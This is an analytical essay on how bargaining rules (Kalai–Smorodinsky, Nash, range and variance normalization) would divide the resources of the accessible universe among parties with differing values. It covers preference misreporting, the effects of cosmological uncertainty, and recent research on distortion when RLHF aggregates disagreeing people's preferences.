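The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and range normalization both use a party's best outcome to set its unit of utility. In a bargain over the long-term future, the best outcome for many parties is to have the entire accessible universe (all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use). No agreement among several parties can give any of them that outcome, and nobody knows how large the accessible universe is. But applying either rule requires knowing how much that outcome is worth to each party.

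### How much there is to claim

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹. The examples below use 10²² stars.

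Spacecraft can't go as far as signals. If they keep up a constant speed, the distance they can reach is proportional to that speed and the volume to its cube, so craft travelling at 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light could. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that self-copying probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.1 billion at 99%. These figures are lower than Ord's partly because the probes coast and lose speed as space expands, and partly because the estimate includes only bright galaxies.

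A total utilitarian would want the entire accessible universe, because every additional star can support more lives worth living. A party whose values have diminishing returns would still prefer more to less. A party that wants distant galaxies left untouched also has a stake in them, because its best outcome requires that nobody else use them. The energy needed is no reason to stop early, since launching probes with 30-gram payloads to every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output in Armstrong and Sandberg's designs.

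Some parties would want less. A party that cares only about life on Earth has no use for other galaxies, and one that wants a civilization whose parts can all influence each other is limited to a smaller region. According to Ord, the largest region in which every point can still affect every other has half the radius of the affectable region, and so an eighth of its volume.

### Parties that value every star equally

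Suppose n parties each want as many stars as possible for their own purposes, value each star equally, and get none if they fail to agree. After range normalization, a party's utility is its share of the stars. Equal gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the Nash solution all give each party 1/n. If the parties were the roughly eight billion people alive today, each would get about two and a half of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. If spacecraft turn out to be slow, the number of galaxies each party gets shrinks in the same proportion, so the parties don't need to agree on the physics.

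The range-normalized sum is useless here because it equals 1 for every division that wastes nothing. A tiny difference in preferences can therefore decide who gets all the stars. Suppose there are two parties, A and B, and B also wants the Earth's forests to survive, which it values as much as a billionth of all the stars. B's range is then larger by one part in a billion, so each star adds very slightly less to the sum if it goes to B than if it goes to A. The sum is largest when A gets every star and B gets its forests. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions, B still gets almost exactly half of the stars.

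Armstrong met the same problem in *Gains from trade*, a 2013 LessWrong post that proposed adding up utilities after scaling each party's utility by its largest possible gain. Commenters pointed out that when two parties both value resources linearly, the rule gives everything to one of them. Armstrong agreed but didn't think this was a flaw, because utilities already include a party's attitude to risk. A party that values resources linearly should be as content with an even chance of getting everything or nothing as with a guaranteed half.

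One commenter replied that the gamble needn't be fair, since a party might be equally likely to meet someone slightly richer, who would take everything, or someone with almost nothing, from whom it would gain very little. Armstrong answered that the argument assumes complete ignorance about whom one will meet. That assumption is hard to defend for a one-time bargain over the whole future among parties whose preferences the designers know.

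### When one party has diminishing returns

Suppose that A still values every star equally, while B values y stars at ln(1 + y). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses logarithmic returns in the same way, in what it calls the "Paretotopia" model of the researcher Eric Drexler. With R stars in total and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

(R − y)/R = ln(1 + y)/ln(1 + R).

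The Nash solution maximizes (R − y) × ln(1 + y). The range-normalized sum is largest when 1 + y = R/ln(1 + R). The table shows how B's share depends on R.

| Total stars | B's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky | B's share, Nash | B's share, range-normalized sum | Fraction of its ideal gain that each party gets under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 45% | 44% | 54% |
| 1 million | 14% | 8% | 7% | 86% |
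| 10²² | 5.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 94% |

B's share of the stars falls as the universe grows, although both parties get closer to their ideals. If A gives up 90% of the stars, it always loses 90% of its ideal gain. If B does, it loses about 2.3 units of utility, which is a sixth of its ideal gain when there are a million stars and less than a twentieth when there are 10²². B can therefore give up a larger share more easily in a larger universe. The number of stars B receives still rises, from less than half a star to about 6 × 10²⁰ under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

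Whether B has a complaint depends on whether we compare gains or resources. B gets 94% of its ideal gain, the same as A, but only 6% of the resources. If both parties had logarithmic values, each would get half of the resources and 98.6% of its ideal gain.

The rules give similar answers for two parties, but this is misleading. Suppose instead that the parties are eight billion people, half of whom value stars as A does and half as B does.

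| Rule | Stars for each person with linear values | Stars for each person with logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.000000013 |
| Nash | 2.4 × 10¹² | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Range-normalized sum | 0 | 2.5 × 10¹² |

Four billion people with linear values can't all get more than one four-billionth of the universe. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution holds everyone else to the same fraction of their ideal gain. A person with logarithmic values therefore gets only about a hundred-millionth of a star, because that is enough to give them one four-billionth of their ideal gain.

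The range-normalized sum goes to the other extreme and favors people with logarithmic values. A first star is worth 1.4% of the ideal gain to a person with logarithmic values and 10⁻²² of it to a person with linear values. Even when the people with logarithmic values have 2.5 trillion stars each, giving one of them another star adds more to the sum than giving it to someone with linear values. Only the Nash solution gives both groups an amount that most people would call large, with roughly a galaxy for each person with logarithmic values.

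### Whether a party's best outcome may ignore the others

The two definitions of the ideal point agree in these examples because everyone starts with nothing, but they differ once the parties have something to lose. Suppose two parties value stars linearly, and without an agreement A would have 10% of them, B would have 40%, and the rest would be wasted.

If each party's best outcome can be any feasible one, it is to have everything, which is a gain of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then divides the remaining half of the stars in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, so A ends up with 40% and B with 60%. If only outcomes that leave the other party at least its disagreement utility count, each party's best is to gain the whole remaining half. The solution then splits that half equally, so A ends up with 35% and B with 65%, as in the Nash solution.

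The unrestricted version favors the party that has less to fall back on, because that party is further from having everything. Part of the distance to A's ideal is B's 40%, which B would never agree to hand over, so this advantage may be less fair than it seems. The restricted version counts only what the parties can create together, so all linear parties have the same ideal gain under it. With many parties the difference is small. If a hundred parties each have less than 1% of the stars without an agreement, their unrestricted ideal gains all lie between 0.99 and 1.

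The choice of ideal point has a larger effect on the sum. With the unrestricted ideal point, dividing by 0.9 and 0.6 makes each of B's stars count 1.5 times as much as each of A's, so the sum is highest when B gets everything. With the restricted one, every star counts the same, so all divisions tie again.

The rule in *Gains from trade* uses the unrestricted version because Armstrong wanted the scale to reflect power. If a republic that spans a galaxy meets a slug that owns at most one leaf, the republic could gain only a leaf by controlling the slug's decisions, whereas the slug could gain a galaxy by controlling the republic's. Dividing each party's utility by its possible gain makes the republic's preferences count for far more than the slug's. In a bargain over stars that nobody has reached yet, though, the parties have no such power unless the stipulated disagreement point gives it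 to them.

Scaling by the largest possible gain can also favor a party with diminishing returns. Suppose A values stars linearly, B values them logarithmically, and each would have half of 10²² stars without an agreement. Getting the other half would add only 0.69 to B's existing utility of 50, so B gets a large multiplier. Armstrong's rule then gives B 72% of the stars, compared with 2% when both parties start from nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves each with half, because an even split is already efficient.

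### Weights that depend on cosmology

If two parties want different things, estimates of how much of the universe is reachable can decide how they divide nearby stars. Suppose A values stars in any galaxy equally, B values only those in the Milky Way, and each gets a utility of 0 if they don't agree. If travel to other galaxies is impossible, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party half of the Milky Way. With ten reachable galaxies of equal size, B gets 91% of it, and with 20 billion, practically all of it. This makes sense as a trade, since A receives the other galaxies. But it means an AI system would have to settle questions about engine design and the expansion of space before it could divide the nearest stars.

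Ord's figures assume the standard model of cosmology, which he warns is not settled. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that the universe's future expansion would be different if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, didn't behave like a constant. If the expansion slowed instead of accelerating, light could eventually reach any galaxy.

A small chance that there are far more reachable stars can dominate the scale. Suppose there are almost certainly 10²² reachable stars, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that there are 10³⁴, and the parties agree in advance on what to do in each case. A's ideal is then an expected 10²⁸ stars, a million times the number that almost certainly exist. B's ideal hardly changes, because its utility is logarithmic. Giving B every star in the smaller universe reduces A's expected gain by only a millionth of its ideal,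 so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 99.998% of them, instead of the 5.7% it would get without the uncertainty. In return, A gets nearly every star in the larger universe. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁴ stars would double A's original ideal of 10²².

In this example, both parties prefer the deal. If they bargained separately for each possible universe, A would get 96% of its ideal gain and B 94%, whereas the deal gives both more than 99.999%. The deal still looks wrong to many people, because A will almost certainly end up with almost nothing. People who object for this reason are objecting to A's values, or to letting the outcome depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate.

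With unbounded values, the ideal may not exist. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses a prior for the size of the entire universe in which the probability density of a volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3). Under this prior, the average volume is infinite. If we cut the distribution off at some maximum, raising the maximum a thousandfold makes the average about ten times larger. The prior describes the whole universe, most of which is out of reach. But if a linear party's beliefs about reachable stars had the same shape, its expected ideal gain would be infinite, and any finite gain would be a zero fraction of it.

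A finite universe guarantees each party a best outcome, but a party may value almost every other outcome at close to nothing by comparison. Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a deliberately absurd theory, exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. If the accessible universe can support N people, a future with N − 100 equally happy people has less than 10⁻³⁰ of the value of the best one. No division of resources with a party whose utility is linear in resources can give exponential utilitarianism a noticeable fraction of its ideal. Both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the Nash solutions therefore assign the entire universe to one party by coin flip.

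Range normalization also depends on each party's worst outcome, which raises a similar problem. Suppose A and B both value stars linearly, but B also considers a universe full of suffering, which nobody wants to create, nine times as far below an empty universe as its best outcome is above it. B's range is then ten times as large as A's, so each star counts a tenth as much for B, and maximizing the sum gives every star to A. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* called this a foible of the 0-to-1 rule, which gives overwhelming weight to theories that happen not to care about anything bad happening. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this problem because it measures utility from the disagreement point.

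### Choosing a different reference point

One possible remedy is to set each party's scale using a smaller prize than the entire accessible universe. The table shows the results for the linear and logarithmic parties, with 10²² stars in total, when we set each party's utility to 1 at various numbers of stars and then either equalize the gains or add them up.

| Amount worth 1 to each party | B's share, equal gains | B's share, largest sum |
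|---|---|---|
| All 10²² stars | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Half of them | 50% | 1.0% |
| One galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | All but 2 × 10¹¹ stars | 4 × 10⁹ stars |

Shrinking the reference set from the whole universe to one galaxy makes A's multiplier 100 billion times larger but only doubles B's. Equalizing the gains then leaves A with two galaxies' worth of stars, while maximizing the sum leaves B with a small part of one galaxy. A smaller reference set makes the scale independent of cosmology, but the outcome then depends almost entirely on the size of the set, and there is no better reason to choose a galaxy than a planet or a cluster of galaxies.

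An equal share of the resources is a less arbitrary reference point. Suppose each party's utility is scaled so that a 1/n share is worth 1 to it. If all parties want the same stars, equalizing gains then gives each of them 1/n, whatever their attitude to risk and however large the universe is. In the example with eight billion people, everyone gets 1.25 trillion stars. When parties want different things, they can trade and all do better than an equal share. The proposal resembles Plant's scheme for trade between moral theories.

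Using equal shares as the reference point assumes much of the answer. Somebody has to decide that equal shares are fair and what counts as an equal share when some galaxies are harder to reach than others. The result also depends on the number of parties, so splitting one value system into two increases its share. Even with this reference point, maximizing the sum of utilities still gives B 1% of the stars in the table.

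Another option is to require bounded utilities. Suppose a party values x stars at x/(x + k), where k is the number of stars that would bring it halfway to complete satisfaction. If the universe is much larger than either party's k, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Nash solution and the range-normalized sum all divide the stars in the ratio of the square roots of the k's. If A has a k of 10¹² and B has a k of 10¹⁰, B gets about 9.1% of the stars. The exact size of the universe no longer matters, and neither does a small chance of a far larger one, since it can add almost nothing to the utility of either party's best outcome.

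A bounded utility function works for parties whose preferences are bounded. Many people's probably are, since few would trade a flourishing galaxy for a one-in-a-trillion chance of two trillion of them. But a total utilitarian might make that trade, and would object that a bounded function replaces their values with someone else's. A rule that imposes a bounded function on them abandons the premise of hypothetical bargaining, which is to take the parties' preferences as they are.

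The Nash solution doesn't use an ideal point. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so its recommendation wouldn't change if we removed the outcomes in which one party has everything, which no one would bring about. It also gave the least extreme division among the eight billion people. B's share still falls from 45% to 2% as the universe grows, but this is because B has diminishing returns, not because the unit of B's utility changes.

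But the Nash solution still depends on remote possibilities. In the example with a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁴ stars, it gives B every star in the ordinary universe. It also can't single out a division when a linear party's expected number of stars is infinite. Every division that gives that party a positive share of the stars in every case, and leaves the others some gain, then has an infinite product of gains.

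The parties could also put off part of the bargain until they know more. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested dividing some resources between theories now and leaving most of the negotiation to the future, when people may better understand how to combine values. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. By then the parties would probably know how fast spacecraft can travel and whether the expansion of space is still accelerating.

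Waiting would remove much of the uncertainty about the number of stars, but it wouldn't settle which rule to use. It would also change what some parties expect to get. In the example with 10³⁴ stars, B's share falls from 99.998% to 5.7% if the parties wait and the universe turns out to be ordinary, so B would want to sign before anyone finds out.

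## New options, losing parties and exaggerated preferences

Parties who wait to learn more about the universe will also discover possible futures they hadn't thought of. Under some rules, the agreement changes when the parties discover a future that none of them would choose.

### An option that nobody would choose

Suppose A and B can agree on plan P, which A favors, plan Q, which B favors, or a compromise M. Both get utility 0 without an agreement. Then someone points out a fourth possible future, W, which A considers as bad as Q and B considers far worse than anything else. The table shows the utilities and their sums after range normalization, which rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

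| Option | A's utility | B's utility | Normalized sum without W | Normalized sum with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| W | 0 | −30 | – | 0 |

Without W, the rule picks M. Adding W stretches B's range from 10 to 40, so each unit of B's utility counts a quarter as much as before. B's preference for M over P shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 on the normalized scale, while A's preference for P over M stays at 0.4, so the rule switches to P. B's utility for W is −30, but any value below −5 would cause the switch.

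Variance normalization gives the same result if all four options are equally likely. If W's probability varies and the other three options share the rest equally, the rule switches to P once W's probability exceeds about 1.8%. Range normalization doesn't depend on probabilities, so an outcome on the list has the same effect however unlikely it is.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both keep M. They measure gains from the disagreement point, so an outcome that leaves B below 0 can't change B's scale. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change when a new option improves a party's best outcome. Suppose the new option is instead T, which gives A 0 and B 12. B's ideal gain rises from 10 to 12, and the solution moves to a lottery that picks M with probability 10/11 and T otherwise, giving A an expected utility of 5.45 and B 6.55. The Nash solution and the range-normalized sum both stay at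 M.

An option that A would never accept can also move the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if the ideal point is calculated from all feasible outcomes. Suppose a new option V gives A −30 and B 20. B's ideal gain doubles, and the solution moves from (6, 6) to (3.75, 7.5). If the ideal point is calculated only from outcomes both parties would accept, the solution stays at M, which is a good reason to prefer that definition.

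### Whether the dependence is a fault

The practical problem with the range-normalized sum is that someone has to write the list of options. A gains 4 units by mentioning W. B can answer by adding a future worth −30 to A and 0 to B, which makes the ranges equal again and restores M as the outcome. The parties would then compete to describe the futures that are worst for each other, and the outcome would depend on what they could imagine.

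Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence because, as with tea and coffee earlier, the strength of a preference shows only in comparisons with other options. On this view, W is evidence that B's preference for M over P is small compared with what B could care about.

The evidence is lopsided, though, because the list includes a catastrophe for B but none for A, and there is probably one for A too. The ranges might be a reasonable basis for comparison if the list covered everything that could happen, leaving no option to add. They are a much worse basis when the list grows as people think of new outcomes.

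In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong argues that the Nash solution's independence matters only if the process that sets the disagreement point is also independent, which he thinks is impossible. Suppose that, if the parties fail to agree, a coin flip decides whose favorite outcome happens. Without V, the disagreement point is (5, 5), and the Nash solution picks M. Adding V makes it B's favorite, so the disagreement point becomes (−10, 10), and the Nash solution gives A −5 and B 11.67. Designers who want independence therefore need a disagreement point that doesn't depend on the list of options, such as a fixed division of resources.

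### Agreements that leave a party worse off

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example where variance normalization makes a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. Two parties each choose between actions a and b. Each cell of the table gives party 1's utility first and party 2's second.

| | Party 2 chooses a | Party 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 chooses a | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
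| Party 1 chooses b | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Each party is better off choosing a whatever the other does, so both get 0 without an agreement. If the four outcomes have equal weight, both utilities have a variance of 2.5, so the normalized sum ranks the outcomes in the same order as the plain sum of utilities. The sum is largest when party 1 chooses b and party 2 chooses a, which lowers party 1's utility from 0 to −1 and raises party 2's from 0 to 3. Range normalization gives the same answer because both utilities have a range of 4.

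Party 2 has nothing to give in return, because 0 is already party 1's best outcome. Treutlein considers it an important requirement that a compromise benefit everyone, since a rational party that expects to lose will not take part.

This objection is weaker when an AI system carries out a hypothetical bargain, because nobody can walk out. Someone who thinks the normalized scale measures what the parties really have at stake could also approve of party 1 losing 1 so that party 2 gains 3. But if the scale is only a convention, it is hard to justify the loss to party 1. And designers who need the support of real people or governments can't assume that those who expect to lose will cooperate.

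Armstrong's rule in *Gains from trade*, the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, measures gains from the disagreement point, but a party can still lose. The commenter Wei Dai gave an example in which Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource and keep it if they don't agree. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as Alice does, values any further amount up to a total of 1.9 units at a ninth of that rate, and has no use for more.

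Bob's largest possible gain is 0.1 and Alice's is 1, so the rule multiplies Bob's utility by ten. As Bob's holdings rise from 1 to 1.9 units, extra resources then count 10/9 as much for him as for Alice. The rule therefore transfers 0.9 units from Alice to Bob, which raises his utility from 1 to 1.1 and cuts hers from 1 to 0.1. Armstrong confirmed the calculation, attributed the result to Bob's low ideal point and thought diminishing returns were a side issue.

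Another commenter showed that the rule can make a party refuse a gift. Suppose Alice has 1.01 units, Carol has 1, and both value resources linearly. The rule then gives everything to Alice, the richer party. Before they bargain, someone offers Alice 0.01 units on the condition that Carol gets 0.03. If Alice accepts, Carol becomes richer and gets everything. The commenter suggested setting the disagreement point before the offer arrives, because Carol would like to control whether Alice accepts.

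Armstrong knew that parties could lose under his rule but expected such cases to be rare. After scaling, neither party can gain more than 1, so if the best available sum of their gains is above 1, both must gain. A commenter doubted that sums this large were common, since better trades are harder to find. In Dai's example, the best sum is 0.1.

Armstrong also argued that the risk is worth taking. Suppose a party doesn't know whether it will face a deal that gives it 1/2 and leaves the other party 1/4 worse off, or the reverse. If everyone accepts both deals, each party gains 1/8 on average. If the rule allows only agreements that harm nobody, each gets 0.

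This is a good argument for bargaining early, but it doesn't require a rule that adds up utilities. Treutlein points out that the Nash solution can be applied to expected utilities across all the situations the parties might face. If the two parties bargain before they know which deal will come up, agreeing to accept both gives each of them an expected gain of 1/8, and the Nash solution recommends it. Neither party then accepts an agreement that is bad for it in expectation. Treutlein also argues that maximizing a sum doesn't count in favor of Armstrong's rule, because every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum.

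### Limiting the choice to outcomes that harm nobody

The simplest fix is Pivato's restriction, which excludes outcomes that leave anyone worse off than they would be under disagreement. In both examples, the parties then stay where they started. Alice and Bob keep one unit each, and the parties in Treutlein's example both choose a.

The repair prevents losses but doesn't share out gains. Suppose that party 2 in Treutlein's example can also do party 1 a favor, which raises party 1's utility by 0.5 and lowers party 2's by 0.5. The two multipliers remain nearly equal. The restricted sum is largest when party 2 does the favor and party 1 chooses b with probability one half. Party 1 then gains nothing and party 2 gains 1. Under the Nash solution, party 1 chooses b with probability one third, so party 1 gains 0.17 and party 2 gains 0.5. When maximizing the unrestricted sum would harm a party,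 maximizing the restricted one tends to leave that party at its disagreement utility.

The restriction also doesn't help parties that start with nothing. In the earlier example of eight billion people and 10²² stars, the range-normalized sum gave no stars to the four billion people with linear values. They would have had none without an agreement, so this outcome satisfies the restriction.

### What each party gains by misstating its preferences

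All these calculations assume that the designers know the parties' true utility functions. If the designers have to ask, the parties will consider which answer gets them the most. In the two-party example, B's true utility is √y. The table shows what happens when A tells the truth and B falsely claims either that its utility is proportional to its share, or that its utility is proportional up to 90% of the resources and that it has no use for the rest.

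| Rule | B's share if truthful | B's share if it claims to be linear | B's share if it claims to need only 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range-normalized sum | 25% | All divisions tie | 90% |
| Variance-normalized sum | 37.5% | All divisions tie | 90% |
| Nash | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 50% | 47.4% |

Range normalization rewards exaggeration. If the parties score a list of options from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins, a party gives up influence by giving any option a middling score. Its best strategy is to pick a threshold and score everything above it 1 and everything below it 0. If everyone does this, the designers learn only which options each party finds acceptable, not how strongly it prefers one to another.

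Variance normalization seems to remove this incentive, because pushing scores to the extremes raises their variance and so lowers the party's multiplier. When one party among many raises an option's score, the option becomes more likely to win, which matters more if the option is already likely to be in contention. The higher score also adds to the variance, in proportion to the weight that the normalizing distribution gives the option. Such a party does best by telling the truth if its own probabilities match that distribution. If it thinks an option is twice as likely to be in contention as the distribution implies, its best claim puts that option about twice as far from the party's average score as it really is.

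B's false claim in the table works because the normalization weights all divisions equally, but B knows A's claims and can work out which divisions might be chosen. So variance normalization protects against exaggeration only when the parties share the designers' beliefs and know little about each other's claims.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies the Nash solution when two parties divide a single good and both can lie about their utilities. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes the result: each party does best by claiming to be as little averse to risk as possible, whatever the other claims. The parties may claim only risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities, so both claim linear utilities and each gets half. In the two-party example, A's true utility is already linear, so only B lies. B's true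 utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707, and A's falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

The incentives to misreport values are much larger in a bargain over the accessible universe. In the example with eight billion people, a person with logarithmic values who successfully claimed to have linear values would get about 25 times as many stars under the Nash solution. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, that person would go from a hundred-millionth of a star to about 2.5 trillion stars. The range-normalized sum gives people with linear values nothing, so they would instead claim to have logarithmic ones. If everyone makes the advantageous claim, each person gets 1.25 trillion stars under all three rules.

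### When both sides exaggerate

Equal division also appears in more general models. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) models two parties dividing several goods, so they can lie about which goods they prefer as well as about their attitudes to risk. No single claim is best against every claim the other party might make. Sobel looks for Nash equilibria, in which neither party could do better by changing only its own claim. For a large class of bargaining rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the equilibria in which both parties claim linear utilities lead to the outcomes of a market where each party starts with an equal share of every good and trades at fixed prices until neither wants to trade any more.

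*Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) applies the same approach to the range-normalized sum and shows that these equal-income market outcomes, calculated from the parties' true utilities, are equilibria there too. With one good, the parties split it evenly. Both claim to be almost completely satisfied with half, and to win more, either would have to claim that a larger share matters more to it than its 0-to-1 scale allows.

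If these equilibria are a good guide to what parties would do, the choice between the rules matters less than the earlier sections suggest. The designers could avoid the lying by giving everyone an equal share and letting them trade. But these equilibria are an imperfect guide. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that Sobel also found equilibria in which the parties don't claim linear utilities, and nobody has characterized all of them.

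Kıbrıs finds a further problem with public goods, which everyone gets if anyone does, like the surviving forests in an earlier example. Linear claims lead to a market-like outcome if every party prefers some of everything to none of something. Without that assumption, even two parties can reach an equilibrium that is inefficient by their true preferences. Many disagreements about the long-term future concern public goods, and parties in these examples often care about only one thing, so the market result may not apply.

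Gómez also shows how much Crawford and Varian's result depends on ruling out claims to enjoy risk. Suppose A claims to value its share x at 1 − √(1 − x), which implies that it prefers gambles. If B truthfully reports that its utility is the square root of its own share, the two reported utilities add up to 1 for every division. The Nash solution then gives each party a reported utility of one half, and B gets a quarter of the resources. In Gómez's model, if the claims are incompatible, a coin flip decides who gets everything. B's true utility for that coin flip is also one half, so B can't do better by changing its claim. Any division that gives B between 25% and 50% can be an equilibrium, and whichever party commits to its claim first can choose the one it likes best.

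Gómez accepts that an arbitrator may forbid parties from claiming to enjoy risk, and the designers of an AI system would be in the same position. But then a party that really does enjoy risk can't say so.

In *Lying in negotiations*, a 2014 post, Armstrong gives a more general argument. Suppose A is honest and B knows A's utility function. B can then get any outcome that the rule would select for some possible partner of A, by claiming to have that partner's utility function. The rule therefore only determines which outcomes B can choose from. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, these are the outcomes that leave both parties better off than disagreement. Armstrong's own rule gives B slightly more options, because it can also leave A worse off than disagreement.

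In the two-party example, this gives B far more than the half it got by claiming linear utility. B can claim that it would rather see the resources wasted than accept less than 99% of them. If its claimed utility is linear above that point, both solutions give it 99.5%. Parties in Crawford and Varian's model can't do this, because everyone knows that each of them prefers any share to none. So parties can cheat more easily if the designer takes their word for how bad disagreement would be than if the designer asks only about their attitudes to risk.

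Armstrong suspects that the only rules immune to lying are variants of letting a randomly chosen party decide everything. Under such a rule, a party does best by naming its true favorite, but the parties give up most of the benefits of trade. He thinks some rule might offer the best compromise between preventing lying and keeping those benefits, though he doesn't identify one.

### If the AI reads preferences instead of asking

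One remedy in *Lying in negotiations* is to infer what the other party really values from its code, history and reactions. An advanced AI system might be able to do this for everyone. B could then no longer pretend to be linear, and it would get a third of the resources under the Nash solution, as intended. The parties would also no longer have to share beliefs for variance normalization to keep them honest.

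People who know that the system will study their behavior can still act as if they had different preferences. To appear to have linear utility, B would have to accept gambles it dislikes, such as an even chance of one unit over a guaranteed 0.4, and would lose 0.13 in expected utility each time. That loss could deter a party if the gambles were as large as the final prize. But everyday gambles are tiny compared with a share of the accessible universe, so a party would lose little by pretending for a few years.

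A party can also change what it really wants. A commenter on *Gains from trade* warned that if somebody enforced Armstrong's rule, the best way to gain would be to modify one's own utility function to attract transfers. The other rules have the same problem. If B could make itself value resources linearly, the Nash solution would raise its share from a third to a half. B would approve of the change in advance, because it already prefers half the resources to a third. Reading B's mind wouldn't prevent this, since its new preferences would be sincere. Under range normalization, a party does best with all-or-nothing values, which a movement could teach its members. An AI system that is itself a party could presumably edit its values more easily than a person could.

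The designers could use the preferences that parties had before the rule became public. This removes the reward for later changes, but it ignores changes that people make for good reasons. Alternatively, the system could estimate what each party would want after careful reflection. A change made only to win a bigger share might not survive that reflection, but somebody would have to decide what counts as careful.

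Reading preferences accurately also penalizes parties that care about others. Suppose A and B divide a resource. A's utility is its own share, x, while B values A's share at half the rate of its own share, y, so B's utility is y + 0.5x. If both get 0 without an agreement, the Nash solution gives everything to A, because A's gains already count as gains for B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B a third. A selfish B would get half under either rule. B values an even split at 0.75 and the Nash outcome at 0.5, so it does better by its own preferences if the designers think it is selfish. If the system can detect B's generosity, B's best remaining option is to stop caring about A before its preferences are read.

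## Experiments with AI systems that combine several value functions

Nobody has run a bargain over the long-term future, but companies that train language models already combine the preferences of many people who disagree. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that scores responses to match the comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The people comparing responses don't report utility functions, so information about how strongly they feel has to come from their choices.

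### What a comparison reveals about strength of preference

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption. A person who values response P at u(P) and response Q at u(Q) chooses P with probability

σ(β × (u(P) − u(Q))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The larger the difference in utility, the more reliably the person picks the better response. The number β sets how quickly that reliability grows.

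Developers lose much of this information when they fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. Suppose β is 5, 70% of users value P at 0.3 and Q at 0, and the other 30% value P at 0 and Q at 1. Q has the higher average utility, 0.30 against 0.21. But P wins 57% of the comparisons, so RLHF favors it, because someone who strongly prefers Q can do no more than choose it every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores generally rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of its comparisons that it wins.

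Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. In the example above, the ratio is 0.30/0.21, or 1.43. They prove that no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee a distortion below

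(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The proof uses a case that comparisons can't resolve. About 2.5% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every response then wins half its comparisons, although the first has 2.5 times the average utility of the rest.

For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least twice this bound. It can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, matches the bound exactly. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in the average comparison. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.

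These results assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is weaker than range normalization, because a user's worst response needn't score 0 or their best 1. The shared unit comes from the separate assumption that β is the same for everyone. Someone who picks P over Q 88% of the time could have a utility difference of 0.4 and a β of 5, or a difference of 1 and a β of 2. Assuming a common β therefore makes a careless respondent look like someone with weak preferences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets this reliability parameter vary between people, but the data can't separate it from differences in reward unless part of the reliability scale is fixed in advance.

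Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, have since tested a method that learns different mixes of responses for different groups of users. Their first study used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the result on ratings held out from training. Their second study used ratings that a language model, playing sixteen personas, gave to six answers to a science question. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, measured against the best single mix for that group.

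| Method | Coffee ratings | Model-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

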